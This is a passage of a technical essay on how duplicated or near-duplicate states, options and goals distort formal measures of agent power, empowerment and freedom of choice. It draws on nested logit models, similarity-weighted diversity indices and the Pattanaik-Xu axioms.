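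The same problem is worse for text, because almost any message has many paraphrases. Suppose an agent can answer a question with "no" or with any of seven wordings of "yes". Its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits if the sensor records the exact wording and 1 bit if it records only the answer. One could represent each sentence's meaning as a point and then add noise, which would blur close paraphrases together. But "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked" may also lie close together, so enough noise to merge the paraphrases could merge the opposites too. What counts as a paraphrase also depends on the reader, since a lawyer would treat "may" and "shall" as different answers.

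### Correlating the rewards

POWER ignores exact duplicates if they share one reward draw. For near-duplicates, the natural extension is to draw separate but correlated rewards. Economists met the same problem long ago in models of how people choose.

A traveller can drive or take a bus. In the standard model, called the logit model, the value of each option is a fixed part plus an independent random error from the Gumbel distribution, and the traveller picks the option with the higher value. If the fixed parts v are equal, half of travellers drive. Now the bus company paints half its buses red and leaves the other half blue. The model treats these as separate options with independent errors, so the share who drive falls to a third, although nobody cares about the colour. The expected value of the best option is

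ln( Σ over options of e^v ) + 0.577.

If v = 0 for every option, repainting raises this from ln 2 to ln 3, ignoring the constant. Painting a bus therefore raises everyone's calculated welfare, just as duplicates raise POWER when the agent can choose between them.

The nested logit model fixes this by putting the buses in a group, or nest, whose errors are correlated. With one car and k equally good buses, the expected value of the best option becomes ln(1 + k^λ) plus the same constant. The correlation between two buses' errors is 1 − λ². When λ is 1, the errors are independent. As λ falls to 0, the errors become identical and the value returns to ln 2 plus the constant. The formula has the same form as Shannon's for channels whose inputs fall into separate groups, with λ log₂ k in place of the capacity of the blue buttons.

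The repair works, but it needs a very high correlation. We can see this in the two-outcome world with rewards that are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. R(A) is independent of the other two, while R(B1) and R(B2) have correlation ρ. When the agent chooses the label, POWER is the expected maximum of the three rewards:

1. For any three numbers, the gaps between the three pairs add up to twice the distance from the smallest to the largest.
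2. These rewards are symmetric around 0, so the expected maximum is half the expected distance from smallest to largest. That is a quarter of the expected sum of the gaps.
3. The mean gap between two such rewards is √(2/π) times the standard deviation of their difference, which is √2 for A and either duplicate and √(2(1 − ρ)) for the two duplicates. This gives POWER(start) = (2 + √(1 − ρ)) / (2√π).

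With random duplicates, the agent compares R(A) with the average of R(B1) and R(B2), which has variance (1 + ρ)/2. The same kind of calculation gives POWER(start) = √((3 + ρ)/(4π)).

| Correlation between duplicates | Nested logit, best option | Share who drive | POWER, agent-chosen | POWER, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.099 | 33% | 0.846 | 0.489 |
| 0.75 | 0.881 | 41% | 0.705 | 0.546 |
| 0.99 | 0.728 | 48% | 0.592 | 0.563 |
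| 1 | 0.693 | 50% | 0.564 | 0.564 |

The spurious rise is proportional to √(1 − ρ), so half of it remains at a correlation of 0.75 and a tenth at 0.99. The spurious fall with random duplicates shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1 − ρ. The rise shrinks more slowly because an agent that can pick the better of two rewards benefits from even a small gap between them, whereas averaging two similar rewards changes very little.

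Someone therefore has to specify how strongly the rewards of each pair of states are correlated. The correlation could fall as the bisimulation distance between the two states rises, but the result would then depend on how quickly the correlation falls.

Correlating rewards also weakens the link between POWER and state-level empowerment, so a modeller who repairs only the rewards will find that the two measures disagree more than before. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment guarantees an agent some benefit when every state has its own independent, normally distributed reward and the agent can pick its best skill after learning the rewards, but that the guarantee disappears for reward distributions that vary much more in some directions than in others. Duplicates with a shared reward are a simple example. An agent that can switch freely among k duplicates has a state-level empowerment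 of about log₂ k bits, yet it earns the same reward whatever it does.

### Weighting states by similarity

A count can also ignore duplicates if the copies split the weight of one state between them. Krakovna and colleagues suggested both unequal weights and partial credit for reaching similar states. In the ten-state world, adding partial credit without changing the weights makes the duplicate problem worse.

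Suppose the door in the right hall leads to one of five duplicates of V, chosen at random, and the agent enters once. Under the original formula, losing V adds 1/14 to the penalty for action a. With credit for similar states, landing in V3 counts fully as reaching V1, because the two are identical. Each duplicate therefore has reachability 1, and losing V adds 5/14. That is more than the 3/14 that action b adds by cutting off three different rooms, so giving credit for similar states creates a reversal that the original formula avoided.

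Weights undo it. Let Z(x, y) be the similarity of two states, from 0 for states with nothing in common to 1 for duplicates, and set

w(x) = 1 / Σ over y of Z(x, y).

The sum includes x itself, so a state unlike any other has weight 1 and each of five duplicates has weight 1/5. The weights of the five lost duplicates add up to 1. Dividing by the total weight of 10 instead of the 14 listed states gives penalties for lost rooms of 1/10 and 3/10, as before the split.

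The weights also work for near-duplicates. If V's five versions have similarity z to one another and the agent can choose among them, together they count as 5/(1 + 4z) rooms. Action b keeps the higher penalty as long as z is above 1/6. For k versions the total is k/(1 + (k − 1)z), which never exceeds 1/z, so at a similarity of 1/3 or more, no number of versions can count as more than three different rooms. If the version is random instead, the partial credit and the weights cancel, and the versions count as exactly one room for any z.

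Ecologists use weights of this kind to measure biodiversity, where two closely related species should count for less than two unrelated ones. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring Diversity*, define an effective number of species from each species' share of the population and a table of similarities. One version of it is

effective number = 2^( −Σ over i of pᵢ log₂ (Zp)ᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the share of species i, and (Zp)ᵢ is the average similarity between species i and an individual drawn at random from the population. If no two species are similar at all, this is 2 to the power of the ordinary entropy. Take shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Ordinary entropy is 1.5 bits, so the effective number is 2^1.5 ≈ 2.83. If the last two species are identical, (Zp)ᵢ is 1/2 for all three and the effective number is 2.

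These shares are also the chances of ending in A, B1 and B2 when an agent presses red half the time and blue leads to B1 or B2 at random. The index therefore corrects the entropic choice of Franzmeyer and colleagues, which rose from 1 bit to 1.5 bits under this split. If B1 and B2 have similarity z instead of 1, the effective number is 2.83/√(1 + z), or about 2.05 at z = 0.9.

With similarity weights, adding a room can lower the total. Suppose two rooms have similarity 0.49, so their total weight is 2/1.49 ≈ 1.342. If we add a third room halfway between them, with similarity 0.7 to each, the total falls slightly, to 2/2.19 + 1/2.4 ≈ 1.330, although the agent has lost nothing and gained an option. One could avoid this by choosing the shares that make the effective number as large as possible, much as empowerment maximises over how often the agent uses each action. The new room could then have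 a share of 0, so adding it would never lower the result. The modeller would still have to supply the similarities, and rooms have no source for these as standard as the genes or family trees that biologists can use.

### Defining goals as sets of states

If goals refer to conditions such as "the lamp is blue", splitting a state doesn't create new goals. Heitzig and Potham represent each goal as the set of states in which it holds. Their measure of a person's power is

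I(s) = log₂ Σ over goals g of C(s, g)^ζ,

where C(s, g) is the discounted probability that the person achieves g from s if they try to. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which makes reliable success count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A goal that the person achieves half the time then counts for only a quarter as much as one they always achieve.

In the two-outcome world, we use the goals "red lamp" and "blue lamp", ignore discounting, and leave out the start state because its goal would already be met. Before the split, the goals are {A} and {B}. The person can achieve both with certainty, so I(start) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. After the split, the second goal becomes {B1, B2}. The person can still achieve it with certainty under all three kinds of split, so the score stays at 1 bit.

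This depends on how the goal list treats duplicates. The table gives the scores for two duplicates and ζ = 2.

| Goals on the list | Unsplit | Agent-chosen duplicates | Random duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lamp, blue lamp | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One for each final state | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 0.58 bits |
| One for each non-empty set of final states | 1.58 bits | 2.81 bits | 2.46 bits |

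With one goal for each final state, duplicates distort the score in the same two directions as they distort POWER with IID rewards. With k random duplicates, the score is log₂(1 + 1/k), so a person who fully controls the lamp has about 0.01 bits of power when there are 100 duplicates. The measure in the last row is even more sensitive when the person can choose the label, because k duplicates belong to so many sets that the score is log₂(2^(k+1) − 1), or almost k + 1 bits.

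Heitzig and Potham's papers differ on which list of goals to use. In a footnote to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they reject goals made of single states, partly because such a list would not behave well when someone refines the model. They suggest dividing the terminal states into groups instead, with one goal for each group. In their 2026 paper, they warn that a separately chosen list can also distort the score, since some goals may come in many more variations than others. In its appendix, they propose avoiding the choice by making every state a goal. This removes one kind of arbitrariness but brings back the sensitivity to duplicates that they warned about in the footnote.

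Duplicates can enter the goal list directly, too. If a designer writes down every goal twice in slightly different words, and the model gives the two versions separate entries, the sum doubles and everyone gains 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham derive their formula from seven axioms, and none of them prevents this. In fact, two of the axioms together require extra goals to add power. One states that adding an unachievable goal changes nothing, and another that power rises whenever a goal becomes easier to achieve. So we can add a duplicate goal in two stages:

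1. Put it on the list with a 0% chance of success, which leaves power unchanged.
2. Raise its chance of success to that of the goal it duplicates, which increases power.

A measure that ignores duplicate goals has to drop neutrality, the axiom that power depends only on how many goals have each chance of success. Under neutrality, a list with "blue" and "red" gets the same score as one with "blue" and "the lamp is blue", as long as the person can achieve everything on both, even though the second list states the same goal twice. One way to avoid this is to weight the goals so that all versions of a single goal together have the weight of one goal.

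Duplicates have less effect on the "goal revelation" of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, which measures what an onlooker could learn about a person's goal. They prove that it depends only on groups of goals that lead the person to behave in the same way. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, an onlooker can learn at most 1 bit. Listing every goal twice therefore leaves goal revelation unchanged. Uneven duplication still matters, because they normally treat every listed goal as equally likely. With three versions of "blue" and one of "red", goal revelation in the two-outcome world falls from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, while Heitzig and Potham's score rises from 1 bit to 2.

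### Should ignoring duplicates be an axiom?

One could simply require any measure of control to give the same score before and after a split. A theorem from the economics of freedom shows what such a requirement rules out. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, compare menus, which are finite sets of options, by how much freedom they offer. They assume three axioms:

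- Indifference: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- Monotonicity: a menu of two different options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus never changes which of them offers more freedom.

Together, these conditions allow only one ranking, by the number of options, though each seems harmless on its own. By that ranking, an agent choosing among 99 copies of a blue room would be much freer than one choosing between a red room and a blue room.

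To see which axiom is at fault, we add the requirement that a duplicate of an option already on the menu makes no difference. Monotonicity clearly has to exclude duplicates, since it would otherwise count {B1, B2} as freer than {B1}. But that change isn't enough:

1. The menu {A, B1} offers more freedom than {A}, because it adds a blue room to a red one.
2. By independence, adding B2 to both menus preserves the ranking, so {A, B1, B2} offers more freedom than {A, B2}.
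3. The only difference between these last two menus is B1, which duplicates B2. They should therefore offer the same freedom.

The independence axiom cannot hold in general, because how much an option adds depends on what is already on the menu. For example, B2 adds a colour to {A} but nothing to {A, B1}. Independence can still hold for options that duplicate nothing on either menu. With that restriction, Pattanaik and Xu's result applies to classes of duplicates instead of individual options, and the only ranking left is by the number of classes, which is the same as merging duplicates first and then counting.

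The new axiom is reasonable for exact duplicates when a measure concerns what an agent can observably bring about, but extending it to near-duplicates would be a mistake. Suppose the lamps in a row of 101 rooms range from blue in the first to red in the last, and the difference between neighbouring rooms is too small to notice. If a near-duplicate never adds freedom, then adding the second room to a menu with only the first makes no difference. Adding the third also makes no difference, because it nearly duplicates the second, and the same is true of each room up to the last. An agent with the full range of colours would then have no more freedom than one confined to a single blue room.

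A better rule for near-duplicates is continuity, meaning that what an option adds should shrink towards zero as it becomes more similar to one already on the menu. Counting exact classes breaks this rule, because the count jumps from 2 to 3 as soon as B2 has any chance of turning red. Noisy sensors, correlated rewards and similarity weights can all satisfy continuity, but they require information about how alike the options are. That information has to come from outside Pattanaik and Xu's framework, which records only which options are on each menu.
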